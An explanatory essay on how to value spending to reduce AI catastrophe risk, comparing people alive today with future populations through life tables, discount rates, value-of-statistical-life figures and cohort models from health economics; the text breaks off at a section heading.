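# When to Spend on Reducing AI Risk: Discounting, Person-Affecting Views and the Survival of People Alive Today

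## The question and the ideas it rests on

Spending on AI safety pays for research, testing and regulation that should make advanced artificial intelligence less likely to cause a catastrophe, including one that kills everyone on Earth. The money is spent now, but the risk falls later. The value of this reduction depends on how much later it comes, who will be alive by then, and whether a benefit should count for less because it comes late or goes to someone not yet born. The answers affect how much to spend, when to spend it, and how soon the world should want advanced AI.

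### One programme, three catastrophe dates

Suppose a government spends $10 billion in 2026 on a safety programme that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe in one particular year by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. That year is 2031, 2046 or 2076, and the catastrophe would kill everyone then alive. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody knows how much $10 billion would really reduce the risk.

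The programme gives each person alive in that year a one-in-a-thousand chance of being saved from death. If 8 billion people are alive, it averts 8 million deaths in expectation, which is the average over many hypothetical repetitions. It saves everyone in one repetition out of 1,000 and changes nothing in the rest.

Who "everyone" is depends on the year. The world has about 8.3 billion people in 2026 and will have more than 9 billion by 2037 and 10 billion by 2058, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections. The US Census Bureau's projections, in *World Population Day* (2026), reach the same marks about two years later. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year; the daily figure is the one Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The table gives rough estimates, separating the people alive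 in 2026 from those born afterwards.

| Catastrophe date | People alive in 2026 and still living | People born since 2026 | Expected deaths averted, first group only | Expected deaths averted, everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 8.0 billion | 0.6 billion | 8.0 million | 8.6 million |
| 2046 | 6.9 billion | 2.6 billion | 6.9 million | 9.5 million |
| 2076 | about 4 billion | about 6 billion | about 4 million | about 10 million |

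The entry for 2076 is the least certain. The United Nations projects that 2.2 billion people will be 65 or older by the late 2070s, and nearly all of them are already alive. Today's young children, who will then be between 50 and 64, should add somewhat under 2 billion more.

Economists and demographers would call the people alive in 2026 a closed cohort, a group that loses members by death and gains none. An open population is everyone alive at a given date, so it changes with both births and deaths. As the catastrophe date moves from 2031 to 2076, the programme's benefit to the closed cohort falls by half, while its benefit to the open population grows by nearly a fifth. So even before any discounting, whether a distant risk matters less than a near one depends on which group is counted.

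The headcount leaves out how many years each person gains. If the programme prevents a catastrophe in 2046, a woman who is 30 in 2026 gains the years from 50 onwards, perhaps thirty or a few more. The twenty years before that don't count, since she would have lived them anyway. If the danger falls in 2076, she is 80, if she is still alive, and has few years left to lose. Someone aged 75 in 2026 has a fair chance of benefiting in the 2031 case and almost none in the others. A girl born in 2040 gains most of a lifetime if the catastrophe is prevented in 2046.

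Three kinds of date matter here. The spending date is when someone uses money or effort to reduce the risk, in this case 2026. The catastrophe date is when the catastrophe would strike if nobody prevented it. The extra years of life are spread over the decades between the catastrophe date and the survivors' eventual deaths from other causes.

Many arguments about timing go wrong because they confuse the first two. Suppose that the catastrophe date is 2046 and the government delays its programme from 2026 to 2036. If the later programme cuts the risk by the same amount, exactly the same people benefit: the 6.9 billion and the 2.6 billion in the middle row. Those who die between 2026 and 2036 would have died before 2046 whenever the government paid. The delay still matters, because the money could earn ten years of interest and the researchers would have ten fewer years to get results. Now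 suppose instead that the government pays in 2026 and the catastrophe date moves from 2046 to 2076. Nearly 3 billion of the people alive today would no longer benefit, although the spending is the same.

Some comparisons change both the date of the spending and the date of the risk. The 2018 essay *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* compares spending $1 billion in 2018 to cut the risk of extinction in 2018 with spending the same sum in 2028 to cut the risk in 2028. It rightly says that if only the people alive in 2018 matter, the later spending is worth less, because some of them will have died. But the loss comes entirely from the risk being ten years later. Spending the money in 2018 to cut the 2028 risk would benefit just as few of them.

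### Hazards, years of life and dollars

A hazard is the chance per year that some event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards compound, so a person who faces a steady 1% annual hazard of death has a 99% chance of surviving one year, a 0.99 × 0.99 chance of surviving two, and about an 82% chance of surviving twenty. Subtracting one percentage point for each year would give 80%. The condition that the event has not happened yet also matters for catastrophes, because a programme that makes 2046 safer helps only if the world gets to 2046, which is assumed in the table above.

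Life expectancy is the average number of years that people have left. For a newborn it was 73.3 years worldwide in 2024, according to a United Nations release carried by Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*. If the hazard of death never changed with age, life expectancy would be one divided by the hazard. Bostrom uses this rule in a thought experiment. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and if that rate lasted for life, they could expect 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. They actually have far fewer because the hazard rises steeply with age.

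A life-year is one year of life for one person. Saving someone with thirty years left saves thirty life-years, and so does giving thirty people one more year each. The 2018 essay measures the stakes of extinction in life-years. With a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, the average person would lose 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow, and 7.6 billion people would together lose 247 billion life-years. Bostrom does a similar subtraction but gets a higher figure, 40 years per person, mainly because he starts from a median age of a little over 30. Both figures are crude because someone who has survived infancy and youth can expect to live past the average for newborns.

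To compare years of life with the cost of a programme, economists need a price for risk. They usually use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page by the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the standard example. In it, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, that reduction would prevent one death among them. Together they would pay $100 × 100,000, so the value of one statistical life is $10 million. The EPA stresses that this figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

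At the same rate, a person who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would pay $100,000, or 1% of $10 million, to avoid a 1% risk, which is a thousand times as large. Jones (2025) builds on this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* and observes that $100,000 exceeds the output of the United States economy per person, about $85,000 a year. The sum can exceed one year's income because it buys protection for all the years a person has left.

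The $100,000 is a rough figure for two reasons. First, official values of a statistical life differ. The current figure under the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, which would make a 1% risk worth $142,000. Second, the calculation extrapolates from much smaller risks. According to the EPA, its regulations typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and people who would pay $100 for a tiny reduction might not pay a thousand times as much for one a thousand times as large, if only because they couldn't afford it.

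The running example stays close to the range the EPA describes. At a VSL of $10 million, cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each person. If the danger were immediate, the cut would be worth about $3.4 trillion to the 343 million people of the United States, and it would cost $10 billion, or $29 each. The gap is so wide that no plausible adjustment for dates would bring the benefit below the cost. Such adjustments begin to matter when the programme works much less well than assumed, or when it competes with another use of the same money.

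Jones adjusts the value of a life for the time between the spending and the catastrophe. He starts with a 40-year-old who has 40 years to live and whose life he values at $10 million. He places the catastrophe ten years ahead, when that person has 30 years left, so he uses three quarters of the value, $7.5 million. This treats every life-year as worth the same $250,000. The EPA instead recommends one central value whatever the age of the people at risk. Under that approach, ageing does not lower the value per person, and only deaths before the catastrophe reduce the total.

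The last of the basic quantities is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a later cost or benefit gets less weight than a present one. At 3% a year, a benefit of $10,000 in 2046 counts for about $5,500 in 2026, and the same benefit in 2076 for about $2,300. At 1%, the figures are roughly $8,200 and $6,000. A discount rate can combine different reasons for giving later benefits less weight. One is pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. Another is the chance of dying before receiving it, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) calls human mortality one of the key justifications for discounting. A steady 1% yearly hazard of death leaves a person with an 82% chance of collecting a benefit in twenty years, the same weight a 1% discount rate would give it. An analyst who has already removed the dead from the count, as the table does, and then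 applies a discount rate that includes mortality has therefore subtracted the same deaths twice. Bostrom avoids this by modelling deaths separately and using the discount rate only for pure time preference.

### Whose gains count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain. Preventing a catastrophe is still a very large good, because the people it would have killed would otherwise lose the rest of their lives. Bostrom uses the term for the interests of people who exist now, but other versions disagree about whether the interests of a girl born in 2040 count.

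An impersonal view counts the welfare of all possible people, including those whose existence depends on the choice. If the world survives 2046, children will be born in 2050 and 2150 who would otherwise never have existed, and this view counts their welfare too. No column of the table includes them, and over a long enough future they could outnumber everyone in it.

### Three decisions

Governments and donors face three decisions about timing and amount, which differ in which date they can choose. When deciding how much to spend, they can hold both dates fixed and vary the sum. Jones's model does this for people alive today by weighing the consumption they would give up against the lives at risk. The question is current partly because present budgets fall short of what such calculations recommend. In an interview published by Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view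 that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output on the problem, more than $310 billion a year, and that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In a 2026 Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discussed whether to spend now or invest first. By an intelligence explosion they mean a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. They argued that large donors who take this prospect seriously could multiply their money ten to a hundred times by investing it, and should give most of it away during the explosion itself. Carol N (2026) replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. She reports that a draft of MacAskill's suggested a large donor might give 5% of the philanthropic budget before the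 end of 2029, and she thinks 30–50% would be more accurate.

The third decision is whether to delay AI itself. A delay would postpone a possible catastrophe, but also any good AI would do, including medical advances that might save some of the 170,000 people who now die each day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models this tradeoff for existing people and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for much longer lives. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Part of their disagreement may be about how much the model is meant to settle. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom writes that he left out the impersonal analysis for length, and that choosing the best timeline all things considered would require factors the paper does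 not cover.

Nobody making these decisions knows when a catastrophe would happen. Jones tries periods of 5 to 20 years. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, starts from the premise that which strategies make sense depends on whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work, is close or far off. A donor in 2026 therefore has to give some weight to each row of the table.

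## Valuing a cut in risk for a fixed group and for a changing population

For a given catastrophe date, the value of a cut in risk depends on the size of the cut, the number of people it protects, and the years each of them would otherwise lose. One formula combines these factors for people alive today, and another does so for everyone alive at that date.

### The two formulas

Call the catastrophe date T, counted in years from now. Let Δ (delta) be the amount by which a programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe at T, given that the world gets that far. In the running example Δ is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001. A closed cohort starts with N(0) members. S(T) is the share of them still alive at T, and e(T) is the average number of years those survivors have left. The life-years that the programme saves, in expectation, are

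Δ × N(0) × S(T) × e(T)

An open population needs only a count at the catastrophe date. If P(T) people are alive then, whenever they were born, and they have m(T) years left on average, the programme saves

Δ × P(T) × m(T)

The spending date appears in neither formula and matters only through Δ, since early money may buy more research than late money.

The closed-cohort formula has a shortcut. Plotting S(t) against time gives the cohort's survival curve, which starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the last member dies. The product S(T) × e(T) equals the area under that curve to the right of T:

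S(T) × e(T) = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = T onwards

This is because there are two ways to add up the years that members live after T. One is to multiply the number alive at T by the average number of years they have left. The other is to add up the number still alive in each year after T. Both give the same total, which is N(0) times the area under the survival curve after T, so the programme saves Δ × N(0) times that area.

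Actuaries do this calculation with life tables. Miller and Hurley (2006), in *Comparing estimated risks for air pollution with risks for other health effects*, demonstrate it for males in England and Wales. They divide the number of deaths at each age by the number of people of that age to get the hazard, then convert each hazard into a chance of surviving the year. Multiplying these chances up to a given age gives the share of newborns who reach it. Adding up the shares gives life expectancy, about 75 years at 1999 death rates. For a population of mixed ages, they repeat the calculation for each age group and add the results.

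If the catastrophe comes one year later, the area shrinks by a strip one year wide and S(T) high. Every member still alive has lived through that year safely, so the programme can no longer save that year of life.

### A worked example

Roughly 8.2 billion people are alive today. If they have 40 years left on average, the simplest survival curve is a straight line from 1 now to 0 in 80 years. It describes a world where everyone dies at exactly 80 and every age group is the same size. In 2046 three quarters of today's people are still alive, with 30 years left on average, so the area under the curve from then on is 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 years per original member. The programme then saves 0.001 × 8.2 billion × 22.5, or 184.5 million life-years.

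| Catastrophe date | Lives saved, closed cohort | Years left per survivor | Life-years saved, closed cohort | Life-years saved, open population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.2 million | 40 | 328 million | 328 million |
| 2031 | 7.7 million | 37.5 | 288 million | 328 million |
| 2046 | 6.2 million | 30 | 185 million | 328 million |
| 2076 | 3.1 million | 15 | 46 million | 328 million |

The value of a cut in risk falls over time for the closed cohort because some members die and the rest get older. By 2076, 37.5% of the original group are still alive, and they have on average 37.5% as many years left as the group had at the start, so the value falls to 14% of what it was. For the open population, the value stays constant. Each year, the 8.2 billion people alive use up 8.2 billion years of remaining life, and 102.5 million babies are born with 80 years each, which adds 8.2 billion years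 back.

People should survive longer than the straight line in the worked example implies, so its average of 40 remaining years is too low. Of the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, about 6.9 billion should still be living in 2046 and about 4 billion in 2076. If the number falls steadily between those dates, the area rule gives about 316 billion years of life before 2076. An average of 40 years each would give 332 billion in total, leaving only four years for each of the 4 billion survivors, many of them in their fifties and sixties. If those survivors have 15 to 20 years left instead, the average for people alive now is between 45 and 48 years. The closed-cohort value therefore still falls, but more slowly than in the worked example.

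A real open population also changes in size and age. The world should have about 10 billion people around 2060, a fifth more than now, but they will be older and so have fewer years left each. If the average remaining life fell from 40 years to 33, ageing would cancel out the growth in numbers, and the value of a given cut in risk would stay the same. In his 2018 essay *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis expected ageing to make later risk reduction somewhat less cost-effective. One reader replied that longer lives would largely make up for this.

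A larger population can almost offset fewer years lost per person. Under the forum version of the essay, another reader counted 25 years of healthy life for each of 9.8 billion people in 2050, a total of 245 billion years. Lewis's estimate for 2018 was 7.6 billion people losing 32.5 years each, a total of 247 billion.

### Lives, life-years or dollars

Leaving the years out of the formula gives a value in lives instead of life-years. In the worked example, moving the catastrophe from now to 2076 cuts the closed-cohort value by 62% in lives and by 86% in life-years.

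The dollar value of the benefit is proportional to the number of lives if each life is valued at $10 million, and to the number of life-years if each life-year is valued at Jones's $250,000. For the fixed group in 2076, the first method gives $31 trillion and the second gives $11.5 trillion. Both totals are too high, because they apply an American price to the whole world, but the ratio between them doesn't depend on the price. It is 40 ÷ 15, the years of life left now divided by the years left in 2076. For an open population that doesn't age, both methods give $82 trillion at every date.

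The evidence on how people value their own remaining years doesn't show which method is right. According to Miller and Hurley, several studies that asked people what they would pay to lower their risk of death found that the value of a life-year falls with age much less than one might expect. Some analysts take this as a reason to value every adult year the same. The $250,000 figure rests on that assumption, which makes an old person's life worth less than a young person's. The EPA's single value per life avoids that result, but it values the life of someone with one year left the same as the life of someone with seventy.

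Another reason Miller and Hurley prefer life-years is that nobody can prevent a death for good. They simulated a permanent 1% cut in death rates in England and Wales from 2005. Deaths fell by about 5,000 in the first year, but after 2047 there were more deaths each year than without the cut, because the population was larger. The gain in life-years kept rising and then levelled off. Averting extinction also postpones deaths, but on a larger scale. Everyone spared will die later of something else, and gains the time in between.

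Adding up life-years assumes that a death is bad in proportion to the years it takes away, and some philosophers disagree. On the time-relative interest account, associated with Jeff McMahan, the badness of death also depends on how strongly the person is psychologically connected to their future self. This makes a 20-year-old's death worse than a two-year-old's, and years far in a person's future count for less. One participant in the forum discussion guessed that the effect might resemble a 2% discount for each further year of life, which would reduce the 40 years of the worked example to about 25. Lewis doubted that the discount would be large, since most people feel continuous with themselves from about age 15 onwards.

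Others in the same discussion raised the view, usually credited to Epicurus, that death is no loss to the person who dies. Anyone who holds both this view and a person-affecting one has little reason to care about a painless extinction, and neither formula applies.

### Lewis's estimate of 2018

Lewis tested the belief that reducing extinction risk is worthwhile only if one counts people who would be born later. He used the closed-cohort formula with T set to zero, which means the spending and the risk occur in the same year, so nobody dies or ages in between.

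Lewis started from the 247 billion life-years that would be lost if everyone died immediately, and assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or 0.0001 a year. He then considered a project, based on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity, that costs $1 billion every year and lowers the risk by a relative 1%. This reduces the yearly risk from 0.0001 to 0.000099, so Δ is one in a million. One millionth of 247 billion life-years is 247,000, so dividing $1 billion by 247,000 gives a cost of about $4,050 per life-year saved in expectation.

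Lewis instead reported a yearly cut in risk of 1.3 in a million, about 330,000 life-years saved, and a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Part of the difference comes from entering the inputs as ranges. For the 1% cut he used a skewed range of 0.5% to 2%, which averages about 1.1%. But $1 billion divided by 330,000 life-years is about $3,030 each, so a larger benefit can't explain the higher mean of $9,200.

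The rest comes from averaging. A simulation draws many possible values for the inputs, works out the cost per life-year for each draw, and averages the results. Suppose that $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 life-years or 900,000. The expected saving is 500,000 life-years, at $2,000 each. Averaging the two possible costs per life-year, $10,000 and $1,111, gives nearly $5,600, most of which comes from the worse draw. A donor who funded many such projects would pay about $2,000 for each life-year saved. For this reason Hoyle and Anderson, in *Whose costs and benefits?*, a 2010 paper on evaluating medical treatments, divide total cost by total benefit instead of averaging the ratios. By that method Lewis's inputs support a figure of $3,000 to $4,000, so his headline figure of $9,200 understates his case by a factor of two or three.

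His conclusion still holds after the correction. He judged that about $10,000 per life-year is poor value compared with the best global health charities but good value compared with extra health spending in rich countries. A commenter put the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, at $3,000 to $7,000 or more. The nets mostly protect children, so if each child saved gains 60 years, that is about $50 to $120 per life-year, still far below $3,000.

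Several inputs are out of date. The population has grown from 7.6 to 8.3 billion, and life expectancy is now 73.3, up from Lewis's figure of 70.5. The mean age of 38 looks too high even for 2018, since the median is only a little over 30 now. Subtracting a mean age from life expectancy at birth also underestimates the years people have left. At the death rates in Miller and Hurley's table, it would give a 50-year-old man 25 more years, but he could expect about 28. With 8.3 billion people and 45 remaining years each, the cost per life-year drops from $4,050 to about $2,700.

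That changes the result much less than different risk figures can. Lewis thought his estimates of the risk, and of how far money could lower it, were towards the conservative end among people who worry about the far future. He also thought the risk was probably lower in 2018 than it would be later in the century. The reader who reached 245 billion years assumed that £5 billion of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, which works out at about £2 per year of healthy life. The number of years at stake is almost the same as in Lewis's estimate. The answers differ about 2,000-fold because a billion pounds lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points in the reader's estimate, while a billion dollars lowers it by 0.0001 percentage points in Lewis's. The reader admitted that £2 was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

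One commenter assumed the $1 billion was a single payment that protects the whole century and got a cost of about $40 per life-year. Lewis replied that the payment recurs every year. He said that if a single payment did protect the whole century, the result would be 100 times better for someone who counts later people fully, and somewhat better than his original figure for someone who counts only people alive at the start.

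The area rule suggests that the second gain is larger than he implied. If people alive in 2018 have 32.5 years left on average, and the share still alive falls in a straight line to zero after 65 years, their benefits add up to about 22 times the first year's benefit, not 100 times. The cost is then about $190 per life-year.

Another estimate from the discussion relies on the cohort-survival assumption. It supposes a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, which an extra $1 billion of safety research would cut to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives at $125 each. But the calculation assumes that all 8 billion will still be alive, with as many years left to live, whenever the catastrophe comes. If it is equally likely in each of the 50 years and the number of survivors falls in a straight line, as in the worked example, an average of 69% will still be alive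 when it comes, and the cost rises to about $180 per life. The cost per life-year rises more, from about $3 to about $6, because the survivors are older. A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses about risk, though it would grow if the danger came mostly near the end of the 50 years.

### Closed and open models in health economics

Health economists face the same choice whenever a treatment or policy will stay in use for years. *Population- versus Cohort-Based Modelling Approaches* (Ethgen and Standaert, 2012) contrasts closed models of a single cohort with population models, which start with everyone who has the disease now and add new patients each year.

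One of their examples is a model of HIV treatment. The closed version followed 1,000 people for the rest of their lives. The open version started with the 10,680 people known to have HIV in the United Kingdom in 1994 and added 1,258 newly diagnosed patients a year for 20 years. They write that most published models are closed and that few modellers explain why.

Whether a model follows a fixed group or a changing population can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Ethgen and Standaert modelled a vaccine against pneumococcal disease both ways. The closed version followed a single group of newborns for 100 years, while the open one used each country's actual mix of ages. The years of life at risk differed between the two versions by 2% for the United Kingdom and by 42% for Mexico. The two would agree only if the age structure and the spread of the disease were the same in both and stayed stable.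 Ethgen and Standaert both worked for GlaxoSmithKline Biologicals, a vaccine maker with a commercial interest in how much benefit such models attribute to vaccines.

Hoyle and Anderson show that the choice of which patients to count can change a decision. They modelled a hypothetical drug for a chronic disease that gets steadily worse. Patients fall ill at 30 on average, and the drug stays in use for 30 years. For newly diagnosed patients, it costs £25,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, which is a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. For patients who already have the disease when the drug arrives, it costs £94,000, because they are 56 on average and more severely ill. For both groups combined, it costs £57,000. A health service willing to pay £60,000 would buy the drug if it counted both groups, but not if it counted only existing patients.

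The gap depends on the disease. There is no gap for a short infection, where existing and future patients are alike, or for a condition such as asthma if the drug brings the same benefit each year. There is a gap when most of the cost comes at the start, as with a cochlear implant for deafness, because older patients have fewer years to use it. This case is closest to AI safety, where the money is spent first and the benefit is the survivors' remaining years of life.

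Work on air pollution is closer still, because it deals with risks of death across whole populations. In 2003, Miller and Hurley's *Life table methods for quantitative impact assessments in chronic mortality* set out the calculation as a grid, with ages down the side and calendar years along the top. Each group born in the same year moves diagonally across the grid as it ages. The people alive at the start, in 2000, fill a triangle, and adding everyone born later completes a rectangle. Miller and Hurley also repeated the calculation for the people alive in 2000 with the cut in death rates delayed until 2015 or 2030, so those people had to survive 15 or 30 years to benefit.

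Miller and Hurley's 2006 report estimates gains for both a fixed group and a changing population. In England and Wales, a cut in fine-particle pollution that lowered adult death rates by 6% would gain 29.4 million life-years for the people alive in 2005, and 39.1 million if births up to 2110 were included. Ending deaths from road accidents would gain 3.4 million and 8.1 million, and ending passive smoking 9.4 million and 13.2 million. Ending passive smoking would therefore gain far more than ending road deaths for people already alive, but less for those born later (3.8 million life-years against 4.8 million). Miller and Hurley explain that many of the men alive in 2005 were past the age at which drivers run the most risk, while lung cancer and heart disease mostly occur later in life.

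Adding groups together can also hide differences between them, as O'Mahony, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2012) argue in *Multicohort Models in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a paper on screening programmes. For example, the £57,000 figure for Hoyle and Anderson's drug does not show that the drug was a bargain for one group and expensive for the other. Estimates for AI risk are likewise easier to judge if they separate people alive today from people born later.

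A different mistake is to replace a mixed group with its average member. Ethgen, Demarteau and Standaert (2009), in *COHORT MODELLING*, simulated a policy that lowers death rates among people over 65. When they gave everyone the group's average age of nearly 76, the policy added 0.10 years of life per person. When they used the actual spread of ages, it added 0.52. (The life expectancies in their abstract differ by 0.68 years, which they don't explain, but either figure is at least five times the first.)

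Assuming that everyone has the average number of years left can miss the entire benefit of reducing the risk of catastrophe in a given year. If all 8.2 billion people alive today had exactly 40 years left, none would be alive in 2076, so this fixed group would gain nothing from a lower risk that year. If their remaining years were instead spread evenly from 0 to 80, which gives the same average, the group would gain 46 million life-years.

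In medicine, each new patient needs more of the drug, so including future patients adds costs as well as benefits and can raise or lower the cost per life-year. But a programme that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe costs the same however many people it protects, so including people born after 2026 can only lower its cost per life-year, as long as their lives are worth living. In the worked example, spending $10 billion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe in 2046 costs $54 per life-year if only people alive today count and $30 if everyone alive at the time does. For a catastrophe in 2076, the figures are about $217 and $30.

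## When one can assume that people alive today will still be alive

The cohort-survival assumption is that people alive today will still be alive at the catastrophe date and will then have as many years left to live as they have now. Ageing makes the second part inaccurate much faster than deaths make the first part inaccurate.

### Survival and ageing over fifty years

Everyone aged 25 or over in mid-2050 was already alive in mid-2025, so population projections can be used to estimate how many people alive in 2025 will survive to 2050. *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, which uses the United Nations' central projection, projects a world population of 9.66 billion in 2050. About 3.25 billion of them will be under 25, according to the UN figures that Liu (2024) compiles in *How many children under 5 worldwide?* That leaves 6.41 billion, or 78% of the 8.2 billion people alive in 2025,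 which means about 22% would die within 25 years.

Other horizons require a count of births and deaths. The yearly UN figures in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) add up to about 690 million deaths and 1.34 billion births between mid-2026 and mid-2036. Those deaths include some children born during the decade. Liu's counts imply that 3 to 4% of the children born in a decade die before it ends, or about 45 million in this case. Subtracting them leaves 645 million deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, or 7.8% of them.

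An estimate that ChatGPT produced for an online argument about AI timing also has 8% of people alive today dying within ten years, but its figures of 25% for twenty years, 49% for thirty and 86% for fifty are far too high. About 3.3 billion people were under 25 in 2025, and in 2075 they will be between 50 and 75. If 86% of the people alive today had died by then, only about 1.1 billion would be left. Even if all the survivors came from the group that was under 25 in 2025, two thirds of that group would have died.

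The table below applies the same method to each horizon. Its last two columns also depend on the average number of years that people alive now have left. The table uses 47 years, from the range of 45 to 48, and 38 of those fall before 2076. The other 9 are an average over everyone alive now, which works out to about 18 years for each person still alive in 2076. For comparison, *World Population Prospects 2019, Volume II* (2019), an older edition of the UN projections, gives a 65-year-old in the early 2070s another 20.3 years on average, and many of the survivors will be older than that.

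| Years from 2026 | Share of today's people who have died | Years left per survivor | Share of life-years already lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 44 | 10% |
| 10 | 8% | 41 | 20% |
| 20 | 17% | 35 | 39% |
| 30 | 28% | 29 | 56% |
| 50 | 52% | 18 | 81% |

A starting average of 45 or 48 years would change the last column by at most four percentage points. Bostrom's rounder figure of 40 years would change it more, because by 2036 the cohort would have lived 9.6 of its 40 years, or 24%. With either figure, the share of life-years already lived after a decade is more than twice the share of people who have died.

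Nearly all of that loss comes from ageing. The average member lives 9.6 years between 2026 and 2036, and 9.2 of those years come from people who are still alive in 2036. The other 0.4 come from people who die during the decade, who make up 8% of the group and live about five more years each. Even over fifty years, survivors account for 24 of the 38 years.

Deaths remove few life-years because most people who die had few left, and this pattern is getting stronger. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or over, compared with 17% in 1995. After a decade, the average survivor in the table has only six fewer years left, although each has lived ten, because the people who died were mostly old and their short remaining lives had lowered the earlier average.

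The gap between the share of people lost and the share of life-years lost is even wider for young adults. According to the *Life Table for Poland 2024*, a man of 26 in a Polish town can expect about 50 more years. Only 1.3% of such men die before 36, and those who reach that age have 40.5 years left on average. In ten years the group therefore loses 1.3% of its members but 20% of its expected life-years. For men aged 90, however, one can't assume survival, because 94% die within ten years at the death rates in the *Abridged Life Tables for Japan, 2024*.

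### A constant hazard compared with real death rates

Models often use a constant hazard of death instead of the survival curve because it keeps the algebra short. For people with 40 years left on average, that hazard is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and the share still alive after T years is e^(−T/40). Under a constant hazard, survivors always have another 40 years left on average, so the number of people and the number of life-years remaining shrink at the same rate.

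| Years from 2026 | People still alive, UN data | Life-years left, UN data | Both, constant hazard of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| 10 | 92% | 80% | 78% |
| 20 | 83% | 61% | 61% |
| 30 | 72% | 44% | 47% |
| 50 | 48% | 19% | 29% |

A constant hazard of death approximates the share of life-years left to within three percentage points for thirty years. But from the start, it underestimates how many people are still alive. It implies that 22% have died after ten years, when the real figure is 8%, and after twenty years it undercounts survivors by nearly 2 billion.

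A group whose members have 40 years left on average uses up a fortieth of its remaining life-years in the first year, whether or not anyone dies, because each member lives one year. Most of that fortieth is ordinary ageing, but nobody ages in the constant-hazard model, so deaths have to account for all of it. The UN projects 63.6 million deaths in 2026, under 0.8% of the world population. A rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, is therefore about right for how fast life-years are used up, but about three times too high for deaths.

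Life tables show that the real hazard of death is far from constant. The Polish man of 36, whose remaining life expectancy is 40.5 years, has a 0.19% chance of dying before his next birthday, a thirteenth of what a constant hazard would imply. For Japanese men, the yearly chance of dying is 15% at age 90 and 40% at age 100.

Whether this matters depends on how much longer the survivors would otherwise live. If the catastrophe happens in 2046 and people have normal lifespans, the constant hazard leaves 5 billion survivors with 40 years each, or about 200 billion life-years. The UN data give 6.9 billion survivors with about 35 years each, or roughly 240 billion. The constant-hazard model has too few survivors but gives each of them too many years, so the two errors largely cancel. The remaining gap arises because the model starts with an average life expectancy of 40 more years instead of 47.

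Suppose that AI in 2046 will either kill everyone or lead to medicine that gives everyone another 1,000 years. A 70-year-old then has as much at stake as a 30-year-old, so the total depends almost entirely on how many people are alive. The constant hazard gives 5 trillion life-years, compared with 6.9 trillion from the UN data, because it counts too few survivors and nothing offsets that error. The shortfall is about a quarter for 2046 and 40% for 2076. The model also exaggerates how many people would die waiting for such medicine. It has 2.5% of people dying in the first year of a delay, when the true figure is under 0.8%.

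Very long lives would also change the error in the cohort-survival assumption. People alive today who survive to 2046 would have far more to lose than people do today, so deaths before 2046, but not ageing, would reduce the value of protecting the cohort then.

### Old countries and young ones

Countries vary widely around the world averages. Italy and Japan have the highest median ages, about 50, according to UN data reported by Inter Press Service. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare puts life expectancy in 2024 at 81 for men and 87 for women. In a population of constant size with those death rates, about one person in 84 would die each year, so 24% would die in twenty years, compared with 17% for the world. Japan's actual share must be higher, because low birth rates have left it with proportionally more old people than such a population would have. At 2024 death rates, 29%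 of Japanese men aged 65 and 53% of women that age would reach 90.

*Global Population Demographics* reports that 45.8% of people in Niger are under 15, compared with 11% in Japan. In twenty years those children will be between 20 and 34. High child mortality reduces the survival of people alive today less than one might expect. In 2019 the United Nations put worldwide deaths in the first year of life at 28 per 1,000 births, and deaths before the age of five at 38. Since nearly three quarters of these deaths come in the first year, most of the small children who die in the next two decades have not been born yet.

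The survival claim therefore holds for longer in a young country, but the claim about remaining years holds only slightly better there. If people there had 55 years left on average, a decade would still use up 17 or 18% of that time.

These differences matter for a national government that counts only its own citizens. The median age is 39.3 in the United States and 29.5 in India, so a calculation for the United States should assume more deaths and fewer remaining years of life than the world table shows. The differences also affect global totals in dollars, because people in rich countries will pay more for a given cut in risk and are older on average. The dollar value of protecting people alive today should therefore fall faster over time than a simple count of lives.

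### Medical progress before the catastrophe

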